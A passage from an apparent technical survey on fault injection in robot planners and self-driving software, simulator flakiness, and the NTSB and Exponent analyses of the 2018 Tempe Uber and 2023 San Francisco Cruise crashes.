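With only three attempts per combination, an altered model that passes all three could still have a true chance of failing there as high as 63%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Averages across the 16 combinations are much better supported. If an altered model passed all 48 of its runs, its average chance of failure would be no more than about 6% at the same level of confidence. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions about single combinations would need more repeats than they could run.

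They also ran both rovers with the unaltered Model1 as a reference. In the most difficult world, the planner often found no plan even without injected faults. An injected fault can hardly make such a mission worse, so the researchers report one set of averages for all four worlds and another for the three easier ones.

### What the second model gained

With faults in Model1, RobotFT missed a smaller share of photographs, communications and returns than Robot1 did. The researchers also counted complete missions, treating a mission as failed if the rover missed even one goal. This measure is harsh because a rover that achieves each of the hardest mission's ten goals with probability 0.95, independently of the others, completes all ten only 60% of the time. The second model reduced the proportion of failed missions by 41% in the three easier worlds and by 29% in all four.

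RobotFT with a faulty Model1 still did worse than Robot1 with a correct one, because it often switched to a sound model too late to repair the damage. For example, a communication window might close 250 seconds into the mission, and the faulty plan might fail at 260 seconds with the rover on the wrong side of an obstacle. Even if Model2 is flawless, no plan it produces can recover the lost window. Powell and colleagues draw the same conclusion and expect a plan analyser to improve the results.

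*Fault tolerant planning* describes the gain in reliability as great and the effect on performance as insignificant. The reliability claim seems generous, given that a single correct model did better than the redundant pair. The performance claim is plausible, because the rover uses one planner at a time in the version tested. But somebody also has to write and maintain another model. Powell and colleagues cite an extra cost of 42% to 71% between functional specification and system testing for one fault-tolerant program in real use, though it was not a robot planner.

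The set-up also favoured redundancy. The researchers injected faults only into Model1, so RobotFT always had a second model without injected faults, whereas in service both models could be wrong. Suppose each model fails in 10% of the situations a rover meets. If the failures are independent, both models fail in 1% of situations. If Model2 also fails in half of the situations where Model1 fails, both fail in 5%. Writing positions as names in one model and coordinates in the other makes some shared mistakes less likely, but it does not prevent mistakes that come from an assumption both models' developers share, such as that the ground is firm.

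The averages are also limited as a forecast of what a given fault will do, because they hide differences between faults. Two altered models that each spoil half of their missions give the same average as one that spoils every mission and one that spoils none. An engineer would urgently want to find the mistake that spoils every mission, but could leave the harmless one alone.

### The model or the surroundings

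Suppose the plan allows 40 seconds for a drive, but the rover takes 70 and misses its window. The model may contain the wrong speed, or the rover may have had to go around an obstacle that no model could have included. The operating system may also have run the steering task late, even though the speed in the model was right and the path was clear. In all three cases, the planner receives the same report, that an action failed or overran.

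FTplan switches planners whether or not a wrong speed in the model caused the failure. The engineers still need to find out whether it did, because a wrong speed left in the model will cause trouble again, and changing a correct model would introduce a fault.

The rover's ability to recover makes the question harder. When a plan fails, IxTeT first attempts *plan repair*, in which the rover continues with the parts that are still usable while the planner fixes the rest. If that doesn't work, the rover usually stops and the planner makes a new plan from the current position. Designers included both methods to cope with unexpected obstacles, but the methods also help when the model is faulty. If the rover misjudges a drive but replans and arrives in time, the recovery masks the fault, and a record of completed missions will not show it.

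To tell whether a wrong speed in the model or a detour around an obstacle made the rover late, it is more useful to change one thing at a time than to repeat the mission in the same world, where the obstacle will be in the same place. If the engineers keep the model and move the obstacles, a wrong speed should make the rover late on most drives, while a detour should delay it only when an obstacle blocks its path. They can also keep the obstacles and restore the original model, as the Toulouse group could do because it had made the alterations itself.

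Even that comparison can mislead when each model gets only three attempts. If an alteration made no difference and both versions failed half the time, the altered model would still fail all three attempts and the original succeed in all three with probability 1/64. The experiment has 448 combinations of altered model, mission and world, so if this were true of all of them, about seven would look like clear proof by chance alone. Someone investigating a real failure is in a worse position, because they have only a single run, the world has since changed, and there is often no model known to be correct.

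Other designers match the recovery to the kind of fault. *A hierarchical fault tolerant architecture for an autonomous robot* describes a simulated airport-inspection robot whose controller uses a fault tree and an ordered set of recovery modules. Its developers tested it by injecting faults and report that it put safety first. A response that fits the fault can be better than a change of planner, but only if the fault is in the tree and the robot's symptoms indicate it. A slow drive is a poor symptom for this purpose because it could mean either a wrong speed or a detour.

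### Failure records from the field

The rover experiments began with the fault already in place, so they could not measure how often such faults occur. Forecasters at the time did have records from robots in use, which showed frequent failures. The mean time between failures was about 8 hours for thirteen mobile robots and 4.6 hours for a museum guide robot. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot with the 8-hour mean has a 37% chance of getting through an eight-hour day without one, and the museum guide robot has an 18% chance.

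From these records, engineers learned mostly about component failures, such as batteries running down and wireless links dropping out. Control systems failed often, leaving the robot unresponsive, out of control or switched off, and the remedy was to reboot. A failure recorded under "control system" could have come from a wrong model, a bug in the engine or a lost message, and people have little reason to find out which once a reboot works.

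Field records would also have been a slow way to study planning models. Suppose one failure in twenty came from a wrong entry in the model. A robot that fails every 8 hours would produce one such failure every 160 hours, and collecting 28 of them would take 4,480 hours. The Toulouse group could test one rover with 28 known faults, 48 runs each, in about 450 hours. But it chose those faults with a mutation tool, and the people who write planning models may make different mistakes, or the same ones much more rarely. A fault that spoils half of all missions adds little to the risk if only one model in a thousand contains it.

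## Injecting faults into self-driving software

The Toulouse group had only 28 altered planning models, few enough to run a full set of missions on each. A driving system has far more places where a fault can occur. It turns camera and laser readings into steering, throttle and brake commands several times a second, and any value it computes in between can be wrong at any moment of a journey. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the University of Illinois and the chip maker Nvidia built three tools for injecting faults into complete driving systems in simulation. The last, DriveFI, also calculates which faults are worth testing.

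*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested a driving agent in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban traffic. The agent was a single neural network trained to drive by imitation, using one camera. AVFI could distort the camera images, flip bits in commands, add noise to the network's internal numbers, and delay, lose or reorder messages. Delaying the car's response to the network's decisions considerably increased traffic violations per kilometre. This result is not very surprising, because a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres during the 30-frame delay that the paper calls "a mere 2 s".

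Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) moved on to Nvidia's own driving software in *Kayotee*. This software has separate modules for perception, mapping, planning and control. Kayotee can corrupt bits in the processor, the values that modules pass to each other, or the final commands to the car, so users can see at which level an error disappears. The paper describes the method but omits results for proprietary reasons. The published numbers come from *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, in which Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) applied DriveFI to Nvidia's DriveAV and to Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

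### From a wrong value to the brakes

Suppose that a stray particle flips a bit in the graphics processor, and the camera software places the car ahead at 60 metres instead of 30. The error has to pass through several stages before it reaches the brakes:

1. Perception combines the camera's estimate with the laser scanner's. It also compares the result with a prediction from earlier frames and gives little weight to a sudden jump. The car ahead may now appear at 35 metres.
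2. Planning chooses a speed for that distance and asks for slightly more throttle than it should.
3. Control smooths the request so that the car doesn't jerk, which removes part of the excess.
4. The car speeds up a little. At the next frame the sensors supply a correct distance, and the software eases off or brakes because the car is now slightly too fast.

The DriveFI experiments used 7.5 frames a second, so an error in one frame lasts about 0.13 seconds. If the error adds 2 m/s² of acceleration, the car gains 0.27 m/s. If the software takes another second to correct this, the car ends up about 0.3 metres too far forward. If the same error lasts for 30 frames and nothing corrects it, the car gains 8 m/s and travels 16 metres too far.

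Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive frames in a run with DriveAV. The car sped up, and the software braked more than in the reference run until it had undone the effect. In a run with Apollo, a throttle fault of the same length came so late that the car had no time to stop. Whether the software can mask an error therefore depends on both when the error occurs and how long it lasts.

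Masking also makes it harder to trace a car's behaviour back to a fault. Zhang, Harman and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) that errors can grow or shrink as they spread through a machine-learning system, which makes it hard for a tester to locate the fault. Someone who saw only the car's movements in the DriveAV run would notice some extra speed and braking, which a downhill stretch of road could also have caused.

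### What random faults did

DriveFI's developers used six short journeys, three on freeways with DriveAV and three in towns with Apollo. They ran each journey 50 times without a fault. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of the nearest object in its path or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. None of the reference runs was hazardous. They then injected faults in several ways:

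| What the researchers changed | Duration of the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One or two random bits in the graphics processor (DriveAV only, 2,400 runs) | One instruction | No hazards |
| Random module outputs, set to random values | One frame | No hazards |
| Random module outputs, set to random values | 10 to 100 frames | No hazards, but smaller margins |
| One chosen module output, set to a fixed value such as full throttle | One frame | No hazards |
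| One chosen module output, set to a fixed value such as full throttle | 10 to 100 frames | A few hazards |

The bit flips changed the driving commands in 1.9% of runs, and the car recovered every time. In another 7.35%, they made the driving software crash or freeze. The car is then safe only if its backup systems work. Jha and colleagues expect that they would, but report no test of them.

Random values that lasted for many frames came closer to causing harm. The largest departure from the centre of the lane rose from 0.34 to 0.7 metres in Apollo, just short of the limit, and from 0.024 to 0.43 metres in DriveAV.

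For the fixed values, the researchers counted how often a fault produced a smaller gap or a larger departure than any of the 50 reference runs. In Apollo this happened in 46% of runs with corrupted steering, 43% with a corrupted lane type, 10% with a corrupted obstacle class and 7% with corrupted throttle. Chance could explain a substantial part of the last two figures, because a run without any fault has a 1 in 51 chance of setting a new extreme on each measure, so up to 4% of harmless runs would also count. DriveAV coped much better with errors about lanes and obstacles, partly because it has a separate neural network that detects free road surface without needing to recognize the objects on it.

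Altogether, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazard. An error that moves the car 0.3 metres too far forward is dangerous only if the car had less than that to spare, and in most frames it has much more. But the runs do not show that random faults are harmless, because even after 2,400 bit flips without a hazard, the true share of hazardous flips could still be as high as about one in 800, at 95% confidence.

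### Calculating which faults matter

DriveFI therefore looks for moments when a single wrong value would use up the margin. Its developers call the method *Bayesian fault injection*. It starts from a measure of safety, δ:

δ = available distance − stopping distance

The available distance is how far the car can travel before it hits something or leaves its lane. The stopping distance is how far it would travel before stopping if it braked as hard as is comfortable. The difference, δ, is the available distance minus the stopping distance, and the car is safe as long as δ is above zero both along the road and sideways. Suppose that at the next frame a pedestrian will be 23 metres ahead and the car will be moving at 15 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, so δ is 0.5 metres.

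To estimate a fault's effect on δ, DriveFI predicts the car's motion one frame later. It uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the picture of the surroundings to the requested commands, then to the smoothed commands and the car's motion. The network contains a copy of this diagram for each of three successive frames, with arrows from each frame to the next. Each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it. The researchers estimated the weights from simulated runs, including runs with random faults because some variables hardly change in normal driving.

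Suppose the weights give this relation:

next speed = present speed + 0.5 × throttle

In the reference run, the current speed is 14.8 m/s and the throttle is 0.4, so the next speed is 15 m/s. To predict the effect of a fault that sets the throttle to 1, DriveFI sets the throttle to 1 in the network and removes the arrows leading into it. Everything the throttle does not influence keeps its value from the reference run. The next speed is then 15.3 m/s and the stopping distance is 23.4 metres, so δ falls to −0.4 metres.

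Removing the arrows is important. In recorded driving, full throttle usually goes with an empty road, because the software chooses it when the road is clear. A calculation that treated full throttle as an ordinary observation would conclude that there was probably no pedestrian. Without the arrows, the throttle is no longer evidence about the road, and the calculation keeps the pedestrian 23 metres ahead.

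Jha and colleagues write do(f) for setting a variable to its faulty value in this way. They call a fault *critical* if the car is safe without it and unsafe with it:

δ > 0 and δ_do(f) ≤ 0

DriveFI tests this condition for every frame of a journey and every fault on a list. It then injects the critical faults into the simulator, one fault per run, to check whether each hazard really occurs.

### What the search found

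The list contained 41 faults, each of which sets one module output to a wrong value for one frame. An Apollo journey has 2,400 frames, so there are 98,400 combinations of fault and frame. Each run takes nine minutes, so testing every combination for a single journey would take 615 days.

DriveFI's calculation picked out 561 critical faults in the three Apollo journeys in less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 hours, and 460 of them, or 82%, led to hazards. According to the paper, 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian, although its criterion for an accident also covers a car that stops 90 centimetres away. The other 5% were lane departures.

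The paper claims that the method is 3,690 times as fast as trying every fault, a figure that compares four hours of calculation with an exhaustive test of one journey. A fairer comparison is between 58 hours, which includes the confirming runs, and the 1,845 days needed to test three journeys exhaustively. By that measure, the method is about 760 times as fast. Neither figure includes the time taken by the runs that supplied data for the network.

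The critical faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. One journey had none, because all the other vehicles stayed in another lane. In the other two journeys, the critical frames came when the software first detected a pedestrian, when the car began to brake, and when it turned with no vehicle ahead to follow. Wrong throttle values made up 24% of the critical faults, wrong inputs to the speed controller 18%, and wrong obstacle classes 15%. More than half of the 41 fault types were never critical.

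Random injection found so little because few combinations of frame and fault are dangerous. A randomly chosen frame has about one chance in 106 of being one of the 68, and in such a frame about seven of the 41 faults, or one in six, are dangerous. A random draw from the list therefore has about one chance in 640 of causing a hazard, and a tester would need about 1,900 runs, or 12 days of simulation, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Bit flips are even less likely to cause a hazard, since only 1.9% of them changed the driving commands. If those behaved like random draws from the list, about one flip in 34,000 would be dangerous.

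### How far to trust the predictions

The confirming runs tested only the faults that the network had selected. Of those, 101 were false alarms, which took up about ten hours of simulation. Missed faults would be more serious, but the researchers do not report searching for them among the nearly 295,000 combinations that the network rejected. Simulating 3,000 of these combinations, chosen at random, would take 19 days, and even if none produced a hazard, the rest could still include nearly 300 dangerous faults.

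The network probably misses some faults, because a weighted sum can describe how throttle affects speed but poorly describes a planner that suddenly switches from following a lane to avoiding an obstacle. The network also predicts only one frame ahead, so it might miss a wrong lane type that takes the car off course over two seconds without making δ negative at the next frame.

The results also depend on the list of faults, which contains brief errors in software that otherwise works as designed. It does not include persistent faults, such as a perception network that never recognizes a certain kind of trailer. As in the rover experiments, the number of dangerous faults doesn't give the probability of an accident, because the researchers did not measure how often such faults occur in service.

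The confirmations may also be unreliable. The simulator spent less than six minutes on each fault on average, so each fault probably got only one run, which is enough only if the simulator gives the same result every time.

### Simulators that give different results for the same input

The Apollo journeys ran in CARLA. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between CARLA runs with the same initial conditions and history of events. DriveFI's reference runs, which had no injected faults, also varied. In one Apollo journey, the smallest gap to an object ahead was 11.19 metres in the median run and 8.7 metres in the closest.

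A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same input. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study that found one third of driving scenarios in CARLA potentially flaky. The share depends heavily on how close the tests are to the line between passing and failing. A 2-metre variation in where a car stops can change the result if the car normally stops 1.2 metres from a pedestrian, but not if it normally stops 10 metres away.

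DriveFI selects moments when the margin is small, so chance variation between runs could affect its results more than most. Some of the 101 false alarms might cause a hazard on a second run, and some of the 460 hazards might not recur. But chance variation can hardly explain most of the 460, because the reference runs never came near the 1-metre limit, while the smallest gap in the runs with critical faults had a median of 0.32 metres.

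The obvious remedy is to repeat each run. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) concludes that the effect of a particular set-up in CARLA can only be studied statistically, over several runs. Its scenarios took about 13 minutes each. Running each fault ten times would extend the 54 hours of confirmation in the DriveFI study to more than three weeks.

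Kayotee synchronizes the simulator with the driving software to limit the differences between runs, and counts a fault as having an effect only if some value leaves the range seen in reference runs. This avoids false alarms, but it records a fault as masked if its effect is smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Repeated runs in one simulator cannot reveal errors that the simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system tested on the same road in three simulators. It failed in two and passed in the third.

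Removing every source of variation would have the same drawback as fixing a planner's random seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists communication delays among the causes of variation in a simulated mobile robot. Real robots have these delays too, and a simulation that always used the same delay would miss the failures that occur only with a longer one.

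### False perceptions, whatever their source

Many different faults can make a car fail to detect a pedestrian, so more recent work often injects the false perception directly. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) alter the information that perception passes to control, regardless of which component might have caused the error. They call this false information a *hallucination*.

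Their simulated car had to cross a junction without traffic lights, where five vehicles on the other road had right of way. They analysed 8,695 runs without hallucinations and 9,661 with them, about 50 for each of 200 settings. Ordinary sensor errors were present throughout, and the car collided in about 1% of the runs without hallucinations. With hallucinations, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high, which corresponds to a collision in 3% to 4% of runs. The types differed considerably:

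| Hallucination | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without hallucinations |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 |
| All positions are rotated | 2.52 |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| The information arrives late | 1.81 |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The details of each hallucination mattered at least as much as its type. A rotation of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but rotations to the left had no clear effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while one of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect. The odds rose sixfold when the missing or invented vehicle was first in line, but fell to about a quarter when it was third. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout and traffic of this particular junction.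 They also used a simple controller, which picks a gap in the traffic and aims for the middle of it. The six types could easily rank differently at another junction or with another controller.

They also report that hallucinations reduced the average smallest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. The hallucinations cannot have caused all of this reduction. In half of the settings, the program decided once, at the start of each run, whether to inject a hallucination for the whole run. It did so with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so only about 18% of these runs contained a hallucination. Yet the average distance in these settings fell by 1.73 metres. If the other 82% had averaged 8.62 metres, like the baseline runs, the distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by an average of 9.5 metres, to below zero.

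Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The injection program may have changed the timing of the simulation, which ran in real time on a laptop. Runs with the injection program on but no hallucinations would be a better reference. The collision figures are more believable because they depend on the probability of a hallucination as expected. The odds of a collision did not rise noticeably when that probability was 1% or 5%, but they were 8.53 times as high when it was 50%.

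Other researchers inject errors at later or higher stages of the driving system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records a driving system's actions on an empty road and replays them with obstacles present, so the car drives as if it had detected nothing. Every safety mechanism in the comparison faces the same wrong actions, so variation in perception cannot favour one of them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupts the car's orders, for example by skipping a checkpoint or sending the car through a restricted area.

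With these methods, engineers can test how a car copes when its software misses a pedestrian before they know everything that could cause this. The methods are less useful after an accident, because an investigator who establishes that the software missed a pedestrian still has to find out whether the cause was dirt on the lens, an overloaded processor or a gap in the training data. Answering that requires experiments that begin with the fault. *FaultGene* (2026) runs such experiments on a test bench with real computing hardware. It delays sensor readings, shifts the sensors' recorded positions and flips bits in the processors, and the resulting errors spread through the driving software.

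## Two road accidents traced back: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In the driving experiments, the researchers knew which fault they had injected. After a road accident, investigators have a single run and, if the car was self-driving, usually a recording of what its sensors and software registered. They look for *but-for causes*, things without which the accident would not have happened. To test a possible cause, they need a *counterfactual run*, a real or imagined repeat of the accident with one thing changed.

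### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division, a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the software's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

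Uber's software sorted every object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions and treated it as new. The software gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

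| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between staying put and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
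| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

When the software first detected the woman, she was about 3 metres from the median, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the lane next to the car's. Comparing those two positions could have shown that she was likely to keep crossing, but the software had already discarded the first one. When she was partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to do so.

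The software then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. An emergency was any situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the same limits. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gently.

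In Tempe the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

### Removing the causes one at a time

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. An attentive driver would probably have noticed the pedestrian once the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. The agency calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. The driver would actually have had longer, because the car would have covered the remaining distance more slowly while braking. Two seconds before impact, the car was about 38 metres from the pedestrian and needed about 22 metres to stop.

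An attentive operator would therefore probably have prevented the death, but it is less certain that a different operator would have been attentive. The NTSB concludes from earlier research that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. This operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road, without incident.

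The agency also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against the complacency that automation produces contributed to the accident. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely looked at the footage, and about five months before the accident it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. In the year before the accident, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The operator in the accident had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Nobody knows whether she behaved the same way on earlier trips, because investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed her footage. If she did, a review of almost any of those trips would have exposed it.

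In the software, the one-second delay looks like the obvious culprit, but removing it alone would hardly have mattered. Avoiding the woman already required harder braking than the limits allowed, so the software would have gone straight to the warning and the gentle slowdown, one second earlier. To reduce the impact much, Uber would also have had to let the car brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision, and to relax the limits. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognized the emergency, which allows a rough estimate of what different kinds of braking would have achieved:

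| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s² per second | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s² per second | About 23 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, the most the tyres could achieve on that road | None: the car stops about 1.5 metres short |

The second row uses Uber's limits at the time, and the third uses the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the accident. The delay, the rule against braking just to soften an impact and the slow build-up each blocked effective braking, so correcting only one would have left the other two in place. An investigator who tested each separately could conclude that none was a cause.

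Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the braking system couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the accident with its system active, in 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle of crossing. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possibilities, not according to how likely each one was, so the results don't imply an 85% chance of avoiding the collision. The simulation also assumed perfect sensors, but a physical test supports its results. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the scene on a closed course with a motorized dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before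 hitting it.

Finally, the NTSB listed the woman's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The car would not have hit her if she had not crossed, but Uber had to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met people crossing in such places and trained for it. No calculation can establish whether a stricter permit process in Arizona would have made Uber change its software or watch its operators.

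### What a simulation of revised software can prove

After the accident, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the braking delay and let the car brake hard to soften an impact. It then simulated the accident with a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, the software in the simulation classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before that impact, and avoided her.

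If the simulation is accurate, the new version as a whole was good enough for that scene, but the result doesn't show which change mattered. The new software classified the woman correctly, which the old software never did. That early classification might have let the car stop in time even with the old braking delay. To separate the causes, Uber would have to restore the old rules one at a time. It would also have to confirm that the old software hits her in the same simulator, since the new software might have succeeded only because the simulated sensor data was clearer than the real data.

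Uber also knew the crash scene when it revised the software, so avoiding this woman was the minimum requirement for the new version. Harder tests would include many different crossings and count how often the car now brakes unnecessarily. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Engineers can test a counterfactual by replaying recorded sensor data to a new version of the software, but once that version brakes, the recording no longer matches what the car's sensors would detect. A simulator has to supply everything after that, including how other people behave. The woman in Tempe looked towards the car about a second before it hit her, and nobody knows whether she would have hurried, stopped or turned back if it had been slowing down.

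### San Francisco: a second movement

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

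Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and a law firm to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission after blacking out large parts of Exponent's. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their scattered timelines into one:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
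|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
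| 5.8 | The software detects the mismatch in wheel speeds and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

After the collision, the software could make an emergency stop or stop in the outermost lane, which may require the car to drive on first. It mistakenly registered a side collision and therefore chose the outermost lane. Exponent traces this mistake to the software's incorrect record of the woman's position. Koopman adds that she was mostly in a blind area close to the car, where its bodywork blocks the laser scanners.

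The car was already in the outermost lane, so even after the mistake about the collision it did not need to move. But its map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so the software did not treat the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. Exponent calls the mistake about the collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, and Cruise described the map error as "not a leading cause". The but-for test does not support this ranking. With a correct map the car would probably have stayed where it was, as it would have if it had judged the collision correctly, so a fault tree would join the two errors with an AND gate.

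The ranking makes sense as a forecast. A car in an inner lane that mistakes a frontal collision for a side collision will keep driving even if its map is perfect. A wrong lane edge causes this kind of harm only when the software has already chosen the wrong response.

In Tempe, the software's changes in classification helped cause the accident. In San Francisco, the software also kept losing its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the impact, because the software was designed to respond to a collision with any non-vehicle as if the car had hit a pedestrian.

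The car stopped because its software detected that one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others and put the car into a restricted mode. This check was unrelated to detecting people. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed the woman if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. It began braking about half a second later. Since no software can react instantly, the car could have braked in time only by responding to something earlier, such as the Nissan hitting her in the next lane. The car's camera recorded that collision, and the software would have had 2.1 seconds to respond. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's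 collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

Koopman points out an even earlier sign. About 4.8 seconds before contact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility.

Exponent also judges that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumes that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a standstill, which is more than the 2.9 seconds available. This comparison is slightly too strict because, as in Tempe, a braking car arrives later than one that doesn't brake. Given the 0.78-second deadline, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision within 2.1 seconds would have missed her. Most of the 2-to-3-second range is longer than that, so the conclusion holds for most drivers.

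In Tempe, an attentive operator who reacted within about 2.7 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. One who took 3 seconds would have hit the woman at less than 20 mph.

### Why a failure table would have called the manoeuvre safe

Pulling over is a standard way for a driverless car to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman notes that, despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. A car stopped in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles, and another driver may run into it. Cruise had also drawn heavy criticism because its stranded cars blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews.

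Suppose an analyst at such a company writes an FMEA row for "collision detector reports a side impact instead of a frontal one". The immediate effect is that the car pulls over when it should have stayed put. With the usual reasons for pulling over in mind, the analyst will probably rate this as a minor inconvenience. To see the danger, the analyst has to combine the car's decision with the true state of the world, as Osborne and colleagues did for their delivery robots:

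| True situation | The car stays put | The car pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle has scraped the side, and nobody is nearby | It blocks a lane | Safe |
| A person is under the car | It causes no further injury by moving | It drags the person |

This works only if somebody thinks of the second row. Koopman reports that Cruise staff, discussing whether the software could have tracked the woman, used words such as "insane hypothetical". Field records would have given them little evidence against that view. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the US road safety regulator, covers 2,759 incident reports from Cruise. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but a car hit the pedestrian in only five.

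An analyst could also add a third option, in which the car waits for a human to look at the camera images. Koopman recommends a short wait like this. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again only 0.05 seconds after stopping. Waiting blocks traffic, but a few seconds' delay would do little harm compared with the injury in the second row.

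In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. This claim is narrower than the one from Uber's simulation, and so easier to believe, because it concerns a single decision after the impact. The update would not have changed the first impact. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, partly because Cruise had gone out of business and its software was no longer in use on public roads, so the update will probably never be tested in a similar crash.

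### What the recordings settled

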